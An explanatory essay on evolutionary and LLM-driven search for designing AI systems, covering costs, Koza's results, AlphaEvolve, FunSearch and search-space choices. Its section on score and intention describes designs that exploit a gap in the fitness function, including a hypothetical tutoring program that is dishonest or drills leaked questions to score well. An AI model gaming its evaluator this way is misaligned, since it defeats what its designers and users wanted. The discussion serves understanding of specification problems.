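# Compute and alignment in the evolutionary design of AI systems

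## How evolutionary search works and what its budget pays for

Evolutionary search is a way of designing things by trial and selection. A computer takes an existing design, makes altered copies, measures how well each one performs, and makes the next copies mostly from the best performers. Engineers have used it to design antennas, electrical circuits and controllers. More recently, researchers have applied it to AI systems, where the evolving design may be a neural network, a rule for training one, or the code that surrounds a language model. Whoever runs such a search has to decide how much computing to use, and then find out whether the top-scoring design is the one they wanted.

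### The loop

The designers begin by supplying a starting design, meaning the program, network or model from which the search sets out, and by deciding which changes the search may make to it. All the designs those changes could reach make up the search space. The designers also write a fitness function, a rule that gives every design a score. The code that applies the rule is the evaluator. The search then repeats a cycle:

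1. Make new candidates by altering the starting design or earlier candidates.
2. Run the evaluator on each candidate to get its score.
3. Select the candidates that will serve as parents for the next round, favouring high scores.
4. Go back to step 1, until the budget runs out or some candidate reaches a target score.

*A Genetic Programming Tutorial*, by Koza and Poli, includes a run small enough to check by hand. The task is to find a program whose output matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. A candidate's score is the area between its curve and the target curve, so here lower is better and zero is perfect. The search begins with four random programs, equivalent to x + 1 (which scores 0.67), x² + 1 (1.0), the constant 2 (about 1.7) and x (2.67).

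Each program is a tree, with operations at the forks and variables or numbers at the tips. Mutation cuts off a branch at random and grows a new random branch in its place. In the worked run it strikes the program 2 + 0 and replaces the 2 with x ÷ x, which always equals 1, and the error drops from about 1.7 to 1.0. Crossover picks a branch in each of two parents (in brackets below) and swaps them:

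```
Parents:      -                 +
             / \               / \
           [+]  0             *   1
           / \               / \
          x   1            [x]  x

Children:     -                 +
             / \               / \
            x   0             *   1
                             / \
                            +   x
                           / \
                          x   1
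```

The left-hand child is x, which is worse than either parent. The right-hand child is (x + 1)·x + 1, which equals the target, so the run stops. Koza and Poli admit that they contrived the example to finish after one generation. Practical populations contain thousands or millions of programs.

Selection is usually looser than "keep the best". Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025), in *ShinkaEvolve*, offer a rule in which a program's chance of becoming a parent depends on its rank r:

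p(r) = r^(−α) / (sum of the same term over all programs)

With α = 0, every program is equally likely to be chosen. As α grows, the rule approaches hill climbing, which always builds on the current leader. For five programs and α = 1, the leader has a 44% chance and the last-placed program has 9%. Weaker programs get a chance because the leader may be at a dead end. When Lange and colleagues tried hill climbing on a circle-packing task, it improved quickly and then stalled, while a rule that balanced each program's score against its number of offspring kept improving.

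### Families of method

The same loop runs under several names, depending on what evolves and how it changes.

- Genetic algorithms evolve strings of fixed length, each encoding a possible answer. Variation flips characters or splices two strings together.
- Genetic programming evolves computer programs, as in the example above, and the programs can grow or shrink.
- Neuroevolution evolves neural networks, by changing the strengths of their connections, the wiring, or both.
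- Evolution strategies work on a list of real numbers. Each round adds random noise to the current list many times over, scores the noisy copies, and shifts the list towards the copies that did well. If the numbers are the weights of a network, this is also neuroevolution.
- LLM-driven evolution gives the job of variation to a large language model (LLM). The model receives a parent program with its score, often alongside a few other good programs, and returns changed code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the best-known system of this kind, from Google DeepMind.

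In 1948 Alan Turing named "genetical or evolutionary search" as one of three routes to machine intelligence. In 1950 he compared the structure of a "child machine" to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Koza (2010) points out in *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* that Turing did not envisage a population of machines or anything like crossover. John Holland's 1975 book *Adaptation in Natural and Artificial Systems* added both, and genetic programming later extended Holland's method from strings to programs. Most searches now use an automated evaluator instead of Turing's human experimenter.

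### Islands and archives

Without intervention, a population tends to fill up with near-copies of its best member. One remedy is to split it into islands, subpopulations that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. In *CodeEvolve*, Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) compared three arrangements on a task of packing 32 circles: no exchange, exchange between all islands, and a ring in which each island exchanges members only with its two neighbours. Only the ring beat AlphaEvolve's published score. Exchange between all islands did barely better than no exchange, which they attributed to lost diversity. The ring looks like a sensible default, but a test on one problem with one language model doesn't show that it is best in general.

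A diversity archive protects variety in another way. In MAP-Elites, a widely used version, the designers choose features that describe a program, such as its length and running time. These features divide programs into cells, and the archive keeps the best program found in each cell. A short, slow program competes only with other short, slow programs, so it can survive with a mediocre score and later contribute an idea to a better one. In the same 32-circle experiments, CodeEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's score only with a MAP-Elites archive.

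### Twenty-six circles

Packing 26 circles into a square of side 1 can illustrate most of what follows. The circles must not overlap or cross the edge, and the goal is to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best known sum was 2.635983 in August 2026, according to Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*. Good packings are hard to find but easy to check. The evaluator is deterministic and needs no language model, which *EvoAlloc* (2026), a study of how to ration evaluations, contrasts with a task of evolving LLM-based problem solvers.

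OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, supplies a starting program for the task. In outline:

```
put circle 1 in the middle of the square
put 8 circles on a ring, 0.3 from the middle
put 16 circles on a ring, 0.7 from the middle
pull any centre that is too far out back to 0.01 from the edge
let each circle grow to the nearest edge, then shrink overlapping pairs
```

It is a poor packing. Nearly all of the outer ring lies outside the square, so its circles are pressed against the edge with a radius of 0.01. The rings and the middle also account for only 25 circles. The 26th stays in a corner, exactly on top of another, and both shrink to nothing. The radii add up to 0.960.

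The evaluator runs the program under a time limit and checks the result. For circle i with centre (xᵢ, yᵢ) and radius rᵢ, it requires

- rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, and the same for yᵢ (the circle is inside the square);
- (xᵢ − xⱼ)² + (yᵢ − yⱼ)² ≥ (rᵢ + rⱼ)² for every other circle j (no overlap).

If every check passes, the score is the sum of the radii. A program that crashes, runs out of time or breaks a rule scores zero. CodeEvolve can include the error log from a failed program in later prompts, so a failed program may still be useful.

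Here is an invented round, with three candidates made from the starting program:

| Candidate | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Moves the stray 26th circle to a free spot at (0.15, 0.15) | 1.068 |
| B | Drops the rings for a 5 × 5 grid of circles of radius 0.1, with the last circle (radius 0.0414) in a gap between four of them | 2.541 |
| C | Same grid, but gives the last circle a radius of 0.05 | 0 (overlap) |

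B is now the most likely parent. A single change of plan has closed most of the gap to the record, but the remaining 0.095 is harder to gain. Real runs are less direct. In the run that Sharma presents in *OpenEvolve*, the program at generation 10 still had a large central circle, now with six around it. By generation 100, it placed the circles at fixed coordinates in staggered rows. The final version called a standard numerical optimiser to find the positions instead of relying on a fixed list.

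That last change affects the budget because each candidate is now itself a search. One slow, compute-intensive call to a language model produces a program that can try millions of arrangements within the evaluator's time limit, using little compute on each. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, used AlphaEvolve this way by default when they wanted good constructions and did not need to interpret the program.

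### What a search costs

To a first approximation, the cost of a search is

total cost = number of candidates × (cost of making one + cost of scoring one)

CodeEvolve's best 26-circle run with a small open-weight model makes a convenient example. It used ten islands for 250 rounds. At one candidate per island per round, that is 2,500 candidates. The bill was $6.20, or about a quarter of a cent per candidate, if all of it went on model calls. Each candidate could run for up to 60 seconds. At an assumed price of five cents per processor-hour, scoring one costs at most 0.08 cents:

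2,500 × ($0.0025 + $0.0008) ≈ $8

Elapsed time is a separate quantity. Scoring 2,500 candidates for a minute each takes about 42 processor-hours, but ten processors working side by side finish in a little over four. Assumpção and colleagues report 6.4 hours for the whole run, and waiting for the model probably explains much of the difference. For a search that proceeds in rounds, with enough processors to handle a whole round at once,

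elapsed time ≈ number of rounds × (time to make a candidate + time to score it)

Extra processors can make a search finish sooner, but they don't reduce the total computation and can increase it. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on a problem about inequalities with between 2 and 20 parallel threads. The 20-thread runs beat the previous best result much sooner but used more model calls in total to do so.

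Which of the two costs is larger depends heavily on the search. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) used a frontier model to write whole programs, at an average of $2.13 per scored candidate. Testing each one on 12 packing problems, at up to two minutes apiece, would add about two cents at the price assumed above. At the other extreme, Lange and colleagues evolved a component of language-model training. Scoring each candidate meant training a model with 556 million parameters, and they stopped after 30 iterations.

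The equation gives the price of candidates, but a candidate may bring no improvement. Sander's first $4.96 of spending raised the combined score on the 12 problems from 59.39 to 59.96, and the next $22.76 added 0.02. Sander's table shows that the starting program had already broken all ten of the packing records for which the run is notable before the first paid call. Eight of those records were also easy to beat. Each was for more than 100 circles but had a lower sum than Packomania's best for 100, so adding a few tiny circles to the 100-circle packing would have beaten it.

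### The score and the intention

If the designers had forgotten the overlap check, candidate C would have scored 2.55 and won the round. The search could then have reached a score of 13 by placing 26 circles of radius 0.5 in the same spot. Nothing in the loop would have malfunctioned, because selection favours whatever scores well. The designers' wish for circles that do not overlap affects selection only if somebody writes it into the evaluator.

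This is the alignment problem in its simplest form. Koza and Poli write that the fitness measure's purpose is "to specify what the human wants", but in practice it specifies only what the human managed to write down. The intended values, meaning what the designers want the system to do and respect whether or not the fitness function captures it, may go well beyond that. For the circles, two inequalities are enough to capture the rest. Suppose instead that the evolving design is a tutoring program, scored by its pupils' marks on a test the next day. The designers presumably also want it to be honest, to leave the pupils able to work alone, and not to drill them on leaked questions. A candidate that fails on all three counts may score just as well or better. A larger budget does not help by itself, because trying more candidates also gives the search more chances to find one that scores well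 for the wrong reason.

Specifying what a search should achieve is slow even in technical fields. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes subject experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints needed to steer the system towards valid solutions. They discovered many of the details they needed to specify only after seeing early results.

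## What earlier increases in computing power produced

The results of earlier evolutionary searches can help set the budget for a new one. The longest record comes from John Koza, whose research group ran genetic programming on five successively faster computer systems between 1987 and 2002. Koza argues that the group's computing power grew roughly tenfold five times, and that its results advanced with each increase, from toy problems to patentable inventions.

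### Koza's five tenfold increases

Koza calls a result "human-competitive" if it meets any one of eight criteria:

1. It matches or improves on a past patent, or would qualify for a new one.
2. It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal once accepted as new.
3. It is at least as good as a result in an archive that a recognised panel of experts maintains.
4. It deserves publication as a new scientific result, whatever its mechanical origin.
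5. It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people have made repeated progress.
6. It is at least as good as a result that counted as an achievement at the time of its discovery.
7. It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty in its field.
8. It wins, or holds its own, in a regulated contest against people or the programs they wrote.

The label "human-competitive" is less demanding than it sounds. It applies to an evolved version of a filter circuit that George Campbell patented in 1917, and to an evolved program that finished in the middle of the rankings among 34 human-written ones in a 1998 robot-football contest. By 2010 Koza knew of 76 such results, in fields from antenna design to quantum computing. Of these, 21 reproduce the function of inventions patented in the 20th century, and seven reproduce the function of inventions patented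 in the 21st. Two more were new inventions for industrial controllers that were patented.

Koza's own group produced 28 results in the period for which he gives machines and speeds. A petacycle is 10¹⁵ processor cycles.

| System | Period | Petacycles per day | Gain over previous row | Human-competitive results | Class of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 0.00216 | – | 0 | Toy problems |
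| 64-node Transtech | 1994–1997 | 0.02 | 9× | 2 | Problems on one-dimensional data, unrelated to patents |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 0.44 | 22× | 12 | Many 20th-century patents |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 3.2 | 7.3× | 2 | Circuit design extended to physical layout |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 30 | 9.4× | 12 | Six 21st-century patents; general solutions with adjustable parameters |
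| Same machine, month-long runs | 2002 | 30 | 9.3× (longer runs) | – | Two patentable inventions |

The gains multiply to a factor of about 130,000. The last one came from running longer. The run that produced the two inventions lasted 28.8 days, while the group's typical run took 3.4. (Those figures give a factor of 8.5, a little below Koza's 9.3.) The runs that duplicated the six 21st-century circuits took 80 hours, or about 10¹⁷ cycles.

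These searches started from random designs that barely worked. In the run that rediscovered Campbell's filter, the best circuit of the first generation contained one capacitor. The final circuit had seven capacitors and seven inductors, arranged in a ladder pattern.

The classes of result rise with computing power, although Koza did the classifying himself and after the fact. The number of results did not always rise with it. The Alpha machine was seven times as fast as the Parsytec but produced two results, compared with the Parsytec's twelve. Koza also warns that differences in chips, software and algorithms make it hard to compare computer time between research groups. He adds that the simulators that scored the candidates used most of the time for most of the 76 results.

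Koza's table also gives no machines or speeds for more than half of the 76 results, because they came after the period it covers. When a conference abstract, *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence by Means of Genetic Programming*, made the same claim about five tenfold increases, the list had 36 results and already included the two inventions of 2002.

### Evolved networks and training rules

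Fifteen years after Koza's longest run, Google researchers began to use large amounts of computing power to evolve neural networks. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers*, Real, Moore and colleagues (2017) evolved networks to classify the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories. The starting design was deliberately poor. It had a single layer and no convolutions, the local filters that good image classifiers relied on. Each of 250 computers repeatedly picked two networks from a population of 1,000, deleted the less accurate one, and trained a mutated copy of the other. An average run took 9 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. The best of five runs reached 94.6% accuracy, and the average was 94.1%. The best hand-designed network in their comparison scored 96.7%.

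In a control experiment without selection, networks reproduced and died at random. Accuracy reached only 87.3% with the same hardware and elapsed time. However, the control performed about 450 times fewer operations, because random changes mostly produced small networks that trained quickly and spent much of their time on setup.

The next search started with more expert knowledge. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) kept a hand-designed overall layout and evolved only the two small modules that the layout repeats. Each run began with random modules and trained 20,000 small networks, which took 450 graphics processors about a week. The researchers also changed the deletion rule to remove the oldest network, regardless of its score. A network that had scored well by luck could therefore not remain a parent indefinitely, and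 its design survived only if its descendants also trained well.

"Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search" enlarged its best design, AmoebaNet-A, and trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs. The network reached 82.8% accuracy, against 81.5% for the best hand-designed network listed in the paper. A version more than five times as large reached 83.9%, so the last point of accuracy came from a bigger network, not more searching. The paper also compared evolution, reinforcement learning and random search, running each five times on the same code with 20,000 networks per run. Evolution and reinforcement learning finished about level, and both beat random search. Evolution got halfway to its final accuracy in roughly half the time reinforcement learning took, which matters most when there isn't time to run the search for the whole week.

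*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) observes that expert-built search spaces of this kind are full of good designs, and that advanced methods often beat random search in them by only a small margin. It removes most of the expert help. Its candidates are whole learning algorithms, each made of three functions, which set up, predict and learn. All three start empty, and mutation fills them from a list of 65 basic mathematical operations. Because the tasks were tiny, one processor core could score 2,000 to 10,000 candidates a second. If all 10,000 processes in the main experiment kept up that rate for the usual five days, each search scored on the order of ten trillion candidates.

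The best evolved algorithm distinguished two CIFAR-10 categories with 84.1% accuracy, while a two-layer neural network reached 82.2% and logistic regression 77.7%. Both baselines were tuned with as much computing power as it took to discover and tune the evolved algorithm. The search also rediscovered several known techniques, including averaging weights over training. But beating a two-layer network was a modest result for 2020, and the search space could not express convolutions.

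*AutoML-Zero* also measures how much selection contributes. In a simplified search space, about one random program in ten million was acceptable on the easy task of fitting a linear relationship, and evolution was five times as efficient as random search. The advantage grew as the tasks got harder, and on nonlinear data random search found no acceptable programs.

The most widely useful product of this line of work is an optimizer, the rule that decides how to adjust a network's weights at each step of training. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved it from the code of AdamW, a strong and standard optimizer. One search used 100 of Google's TPU v2 chips for three days and generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. Only 20,000 to 30,000 had to be run, because most of the others duplicated programs that already had a score. The whole project,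 with five searches and a second round from the best program, used about 3,000 chip-days.

Chen and colleagues simplified the winning program into an optimizer called Lion. It stores one running average for each weight, whereas AdamW stores two, and moves every weight by the same amount. Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one family of image models by up to 2%, and in one pre-training setting it cut the computing needed by up to four-fifths. Google uses it in a model for search advertising. But on some large language and image-text datasets, the difference from AdamW was not statistically significant.

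Random search and tuning AdamW's constants without changing its structure both did worse, even with four times the compute. In a separate test, the best of two million random programs was still well behind AdamW. The compute used by the evolutionary search looks reasonable for something that many later training runs can reuse, since a single large run may occupy 512 newer chips for days, but it looks less reasonable where scoring is slow. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left this kind of search out of its experiments, citing the 30,000 evaluations in one Lion run and the compute-intensive simulations that reinforcement learning would need for each.

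### From millions of samples to thousands

All these searches made their changes at random. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, introduced FunSearch, which uses a language model to make the changes. FunSearch evolves a short function that constructs a mathematical object. One of its targets was the cap set problem, which is to choose as many points as possible from a grid with three positions in each dimension, with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch raised the record from 496 points to 512.

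AlphaEvolve followed in 2025. Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One Python function of up to 10–20 lines | Whole files of up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Programs drawn from the language model | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small; larger ones brought no benefit | Frontier models; better ones help |
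| Contents of the prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, feedback and background on the problem |
| Scoring one candidate | At most 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialised chips |
| Objectives | One | Several at once |

AlphaEvolve uses thousands of candidates where FunSearch used millions, but scoring them can take about as much computing. At 20 minutes each, a million FunSearch candidates would take about 330,000 processor-hours to score. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours scoring one AlphaEvolve candidate, and at that rate 3,000 candidates would take 300,000 compute-hours. Both figures are upper limits, and many runs would use far less.

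An AlphaEvolve user marks the parts of a program that may change and supplies the evaluator. The original version sent most prompts to a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to generate many candidates, and some to the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which occasionally produced better ideas. The models usually return edits to specific passages. The system then runs new candidates through increasingly difficult tests and discards weak ones before the stages that need more compute.

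AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices, measured by the number of multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a method needing 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement of its kind in 56 years. It developed the search program through 15 successive mutations. AlphaEvolve also reduced the best known count for 13 other matrix sizes.

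On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Many of the gains were small. The best sum of radii for the 26 circles rose from 2.6340 to 2.6358, and a bound on a problem of Paul Erdős fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. Georgiev and colleagues report that in a later trial on 67 problems, AlphaEvolve equalled the best known results on most, improved several and fell short on others. They think human experts could probably have matched some of the improvements with traditional methods. AlphaEvolve's advantage was that it could work through many problems with little expert attention to each.

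The practical uses come from the 2025 paper and from an update that Novikov and colleagues published in May 2026:

| Use | Reported effect | Year of report |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling jobs in Google's data centres | Recovers 0.7% of total computing capacity | 2025 |
| Matrix multiplication code for training Gemini | 23% faster, which cuts total training time by 1% | 2025 |
| Attention code, a core part of language models | 32% faster | 2025 |
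| Google's Spanner database | 20% less surplus writing to storage | 2026 |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting variants | 2026 |
| Neural network for planning power flow in electricity grids | Finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% | 2026 |
| Circuits for a quantum processor | Error ten times lower | 2026 |
| Training a large model at Klarna, a payments company | Twice as fast | 2026 |
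| Delivery routes at FM Logistic | 10.4% more efficient | 2026 |

AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's chips, although standard design software later made the same change independently. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to computing on encrypted data.

The data-centre result has the strongest support. Google tested the new rule on workloads that the search had not seen, then installed the rule everywhere and confirmed the gain by measuring it. For the newer uses, the update gives the size of the improvement but not the amount of computing used or the number of failed attempts. These results are evidence that the method works on practical problems, but a planner can't use them to estimate how much improvement a given computing budget will produce.

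### Whether more computing finds more

Taken in order, these cases suggest that bigger budgets bring better designs, but other things changed along with the budgets. In 1996 Koza's group began to evolve instructions for growing a circuit from a single wire, and most of its patent-related results came after that change. The 2018 image-classifier search used a different search space and deletion rule from the 2017 search. From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve, every row of the comparison changed, including the source of the variation. Human effort also varied, as Georgiev and colleagues usually spent no more than a few hours preparing a problem, whereas the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* spent months.

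Some of these other changes clearly matter. Novikov and colleagues removed AlphaEvolve's components one at a time while keeping the computing budget fixed. Results got markedly worse when they used only a small language model, left background information out of the prompts, or allowed only one function to evolve. Better search spaces can even replace hardware. According to Real and colleagues in *AutoML-Zero*, better search spaces helped cut the hardware used in comparable searches for network designs from hundreds of graphics processors to a single one over two years. More recently, Assumpção and colleagues matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine benchmark problems with an open-source system.

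Experiments that change little except computing power are rarer and support a more limited claim. In the 2017 work on image classifiers, Real and colleagues assigned one computer to every four networks and let populations of different sizes evolve for the same length of time. Larger populations therefore had more computing power, and they reached higher accuracy. In the AlphaEvolve thread experiment, extra parallel computing produced good results sooner but at a higher total cost.

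The Lion searches levelled off after about 300,000 programs, until Chen and colleagues restarted them from the best program so far. A more serious problem was that the search scored programs on small training tasks, and after some point more computing could raise that score while making the optimizer worse at the larger tasks it was meant for. This decline began early in about half of 50 runs.

The published record also leaves out most failures. Koza lists the successes he knew of but not the number of attempts made. The 2017 image-classifier paper includes, with marked exceptions, only experiments that its authors could reproduce. Georgiev and colleagues, unusually, name the problems on which AlphaEvolve fell short. Without a count of failures, nobody can estimate the odds of success, which matter for budgeting because seventy-six successes in a hundred attempts would justify a very different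 budget from seventy-six in ten thousand.

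## Choosing the starting design, the search space and the source of changes

Two evolutionary searches with equal compute budgets can produce very different results, depending on where their designers chose to start, which changes they allowed, and what they used to make those changes, all decided before the search began. An evolutionary search advances in small steps, and each step normally has to score well enough to survive before the next can build on it. A chain of such steps may lead to an excellent result from one starting design but not from another, and where no chain exists, more computing does not help.

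Stimpson (2011), in *Toward Measuring the Scaling of Genetic Programming*, built an extreme case with only 49 possible designs, each a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 6. The pairs (2, 5) and (5, 2) get the top score of 8. Six other pairs, such as (0, 3), score 6, and none scores 7. Mutation changes one number at a time, and changing either number of (0, 3) towards (2, 5) drops the score to 3. Runs succeeded at once if their random starting population contained a winning pair, but about a third of runs got stuck. Stimpson ran one of these for 100 million generations, and it never scored above 6. A hundred random guesses would have had a 98% chance of finding a winning pair.

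### The density of working programs

Most search spaces do offer a way through, and the practical question is how long it takes. Stimpson relates this to the density of working programs, D, which is the fraction of all programs in the search space that do the job as they stand. He estimated D by generating random programs and counting the ones that worked. He then measured G, the median number of generations that evolution needed to produce a working program, and found that roughly

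G ∝ 1/√D

If the density falls a hundredfold, the search needs about ten times as many generations, because the square root of 100 is 10. Random guessing would need a hundred times as many guesses.

The main task he gave the programs was to sort a list of numbers. Giving them more variables made the task harder, because there were more ways to pick the wrong one. The last two columns below follow from his measurements and the population of 20 programs.

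| Search space | Density of working programs | Median generations | Programs scored by evolution | Random guesses for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables | 1 in 760 | 242 | 4,800 | 530 |
| 5 variables | 1 in 5,200 | 772 | 15,000 | 3,600 |
| 10 variables | 1 in 43,000 | 2,675 | 53,000 | 30,000 |
| 20 variables | 1 in 470,000 | 10,580 | 212,000 | 330,000 |
| 2 variables, low-level statements | 1 in 31 million | 34,934 | 700,000 | 21 million |

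In the easiest space, evolution evaluates nine times as many programs as random guessing would. It starts to need fewer evaluations than guessing somewhere between 10 and 20 variables, and in the last row of the table it needs about a thirtieth as many. This fits AutoML-Zero, the search that started from empty functions, where evolution's advantage over random search also grew as the tasks got harder.

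The square-root rule slightly underestimates how fast the number of generations grows. Between 2 and 20 variables the density falls by a factor of 620, which should multiply the generations by 25, but they rose by a factor of 44. The rule also failed when Stimpson varied the length of the programs. His test systems were also tiny. The sorting programs had 3 to 30 statements, and the other program-like task was to check whether a string of four to six bits contains an odd number of ones.

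The low-level row supports the most useful lesson for a designer, which is Stimpson's advice to use the most powerful statements available. His high-level language had single statements for "loop" and for "compare two numbers and swap them if they are out of order", so a simple sorting program took three statements. In the low-level language the same program took 12, and evolution needed 144 times as many generations. The circle-packing example follows the same advice by letting candidates call a standard numerical optimiser.

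The density of working programs does not alone determine how many generations the search takes. A third, intermediate language had about 80 times as many working programs as the low-level one, yet took nearly as many generations. Stimpson's tentative explanation is that loops were hard to build in this language, while a single compare-and-swap statement raised the score a little anywhere in the program. A mutation could therefore break a half-built loop and still raise the score.

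### Starting from something that works

Even when evolution starts from a working program, adding a feature can take more generations than evolving the original program did. In *Evolving a New Feature for a Working Program*, Stimpson (2011) first evolved programs that sort in ascending order, then required them to sort in either direction depending on a switch. Descending order is no harder than ascending order by itself, but the second stage took at least six times as many generations as the first in every setting he tried, because the programs had to gain the new ability without losing the old one.

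The fitness function affected whether the two-stage approach was faster than evolving the full task from scratch. With ten variables and equal weight on both directions, the two stages took about 540 generations in total, while starting from scratch took 1,319. When ascending order counted double, the two stages took about 970 and starting from scratch took 649. Under equal weights, a program that always sorts in ascending order scores zero, the same as one that does nothing, so a search from scratch gets no credit for learning half the task. Double weighting gives that program a third of the full score. These figures are noisy, since repeats of the same setting sometimes differed by a factor of two. Still, starting from a working program seems to help most when the fitness function gives little credit for partial progress.

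### Changing the search space

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared the ShinkaEvolve system with two much simpler sampling methods on problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. One of the problems, the uncertainty inequality, concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a mixture of waves. Each of the two curves stops dipping below the axis at some distance from zero, and for a certain class of functions, the product of the two distances can never fall below some constant. Mathematicians don't know the constant, but every function in the class gives an upper limit on it, so lower results are better.

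The usual formulation builds the function from four standard polynomials with adjustable weights. Using it, AlphaEvolve improved the best result from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three methods that Gideoni and colleagues ran also reached 0.3521. When they allowed eight polynomials instead of four and rescaled them to keep the arithmetic stable, all three methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget. Changing the formulation improved the result about twenty times as much as searching within the old one had.

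They also ran the reverse experiment, shrinking the search space for three other problems. In circle packing, they capped each circle's radius at 0.1, although good solutions use radii of up to about 0.13. All three methods again reached the same score. The paper gives it as 2.514, probably a misprint for 2.541, the score of the earlier example's 5 × 5 grid under the same limit. On a problem of Paul Erdős about overlapping functions, they limited each function to ten steps, and every method reached only 0.3824, compared with a best known value of 0.3809 (lower is better).

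If several different methods stop at the same score, a new formulation will probably help more than a larger budget. But a larger search space isn't always better. Adding variables to Stimpson's sorting programs enlarged the space and only made working programs rarer. The extra polynomials helped because the larger space contained better answers that the searches could still find. In all these systems a person has to supply the formulation, which leads Gideoni and colleagues to question how open-ended the searches are.

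### Hints in the prompt

In LLM-driven evolution, the prompt also affects which designs the search tries. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for the 26-circle problem includes the best known score, suggestions to mix a hexagonal pattern with other arrangements and to put larger circles in the middle, and the names of optimisation routines for setting the radii. Gideoni and colleagues ran the system three times with this prompt and three times with one that gave only the task, the checking code and the time limit. All three runs with the hints reached the best score, but only one of the three without them did. This is weak evidence because there were so few runs. If four of the six runs would have succeeded with either prompt, all three hinted runs would be among those four by chance one time in five.

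The same hints made the two simpler methods slightly worse. The score fell from 2.632 to 2.626 for independent sampling, which draws programs from the model without showing it earlier results. It fell from 2.636 to 2.621 for the method that shows the model a few earlier programs that ran successfully. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote the hints to correct that system's typical mistakes, which differ from those of other methods.

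Independent sampling did benefit from a different kind of help, a ready-made function that calculates the best possible radii for any given set of centres. With the centres fixed, the rule against overlap only limits the sum of two radii to the known distance between their centres, and linear programming, a standard method, solves such problems exactly. The search then has to find 52 coordinates instead of 78 numbers. With this function and 1,000 samples, independent sampling matched ShinkaEvolve's best score.

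### Evolving a program that searches

A candidate can itself be a search procedure, as in the circle-packing example, so one slow model call leads to many fast trials. Georgiev and colleagues call this AlphaEvolve's "search mode". The evaluator runs each procedure for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and scores it by the best construction it finds. If checking one arrangement takes a tenth of a millisecond, each model call leads to a million trials, and a thousand calls lead to a billion.

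The evaluator can also start each procedure from the best construction so far and score it on how much it improves that construction. Procedures that explore widely tend to do well early in a run, and those that make fine adjustments tend to do better later. A chain of programs often produces the final construction, so the last program may not be able to reproduce it from scratch. Anyone who wants to reuse that program, and not just its output, should test this first.

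These programs are also hard to interpret. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a general pattern, they used a "generalizer mode", in which one program must produce a good construction for any problem size and is scored on a range of sizes. Finding such a program is harder, but one result, on Nikodym sets in finite geometry, inspired a new paper by Terence Tao, one of the four authors. In either mode, AlphaEvolve did best on problems where the score improved smoothly as the design improved, and it sometimes did poorly on others.

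### Random edits and language-model edits

Stimpson's rule implies that random mutation quickly becomes impractical as programs get longer. He imagines a language with ten possible statements in which the number of working programs grows as the square root of the number of all programs. A task that needs 20 statements would take about 10⁵ generations, one that needs 40 would take 10¹⁰, and one that needs 160 would take 10⁴⁰, which is more than any hardware could run. This estimate extrapolates far from very small experiments, but it helps explain why AlphaEvolve can work on files of hundreds of lines when earlier searches could not. A language model trained on human code doesn't draw its changes evenly from all possible programs, so working programs are much more common among its suggestions than in the search space as a whole.

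Brownlee, Callan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model based mutations in genetic improvement*, compared conventional random edits with edits written by a language model on five open-source Java projects. The conventional edits copied, deleted, replaced or swapped statements at random. For the others, the researchers gave the model a block of code and asked for alternative versions. They generated 1,000 edits of each type and checked whether each changed program still passed its tests.

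| Source of edits | Average share that passed the tests |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (OpenAI) | 77% |
| Mistral, a medium-sized model run locally | 31% |
| Random statement edits | 12% |
| TinyDolphin, a small model run locally | 7% |

The models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. A high pass rate also doesn't guarantee useful edits, since rewriting a loop in an equivalent form passes every test and improves nothing. When Brownlee and colleagues searched for faster programs, Mistral's edits gave the largest speed-ups on three projects and GPT-3.5 Turbo's on the other two, despite the gap in pass rates. The language models also produced fewer distinct edits than random mutation did, so part of the search budget went on repeats. Adding examples of useful changes to the prompt made matters worse, partly because the models tended to copy the examples.

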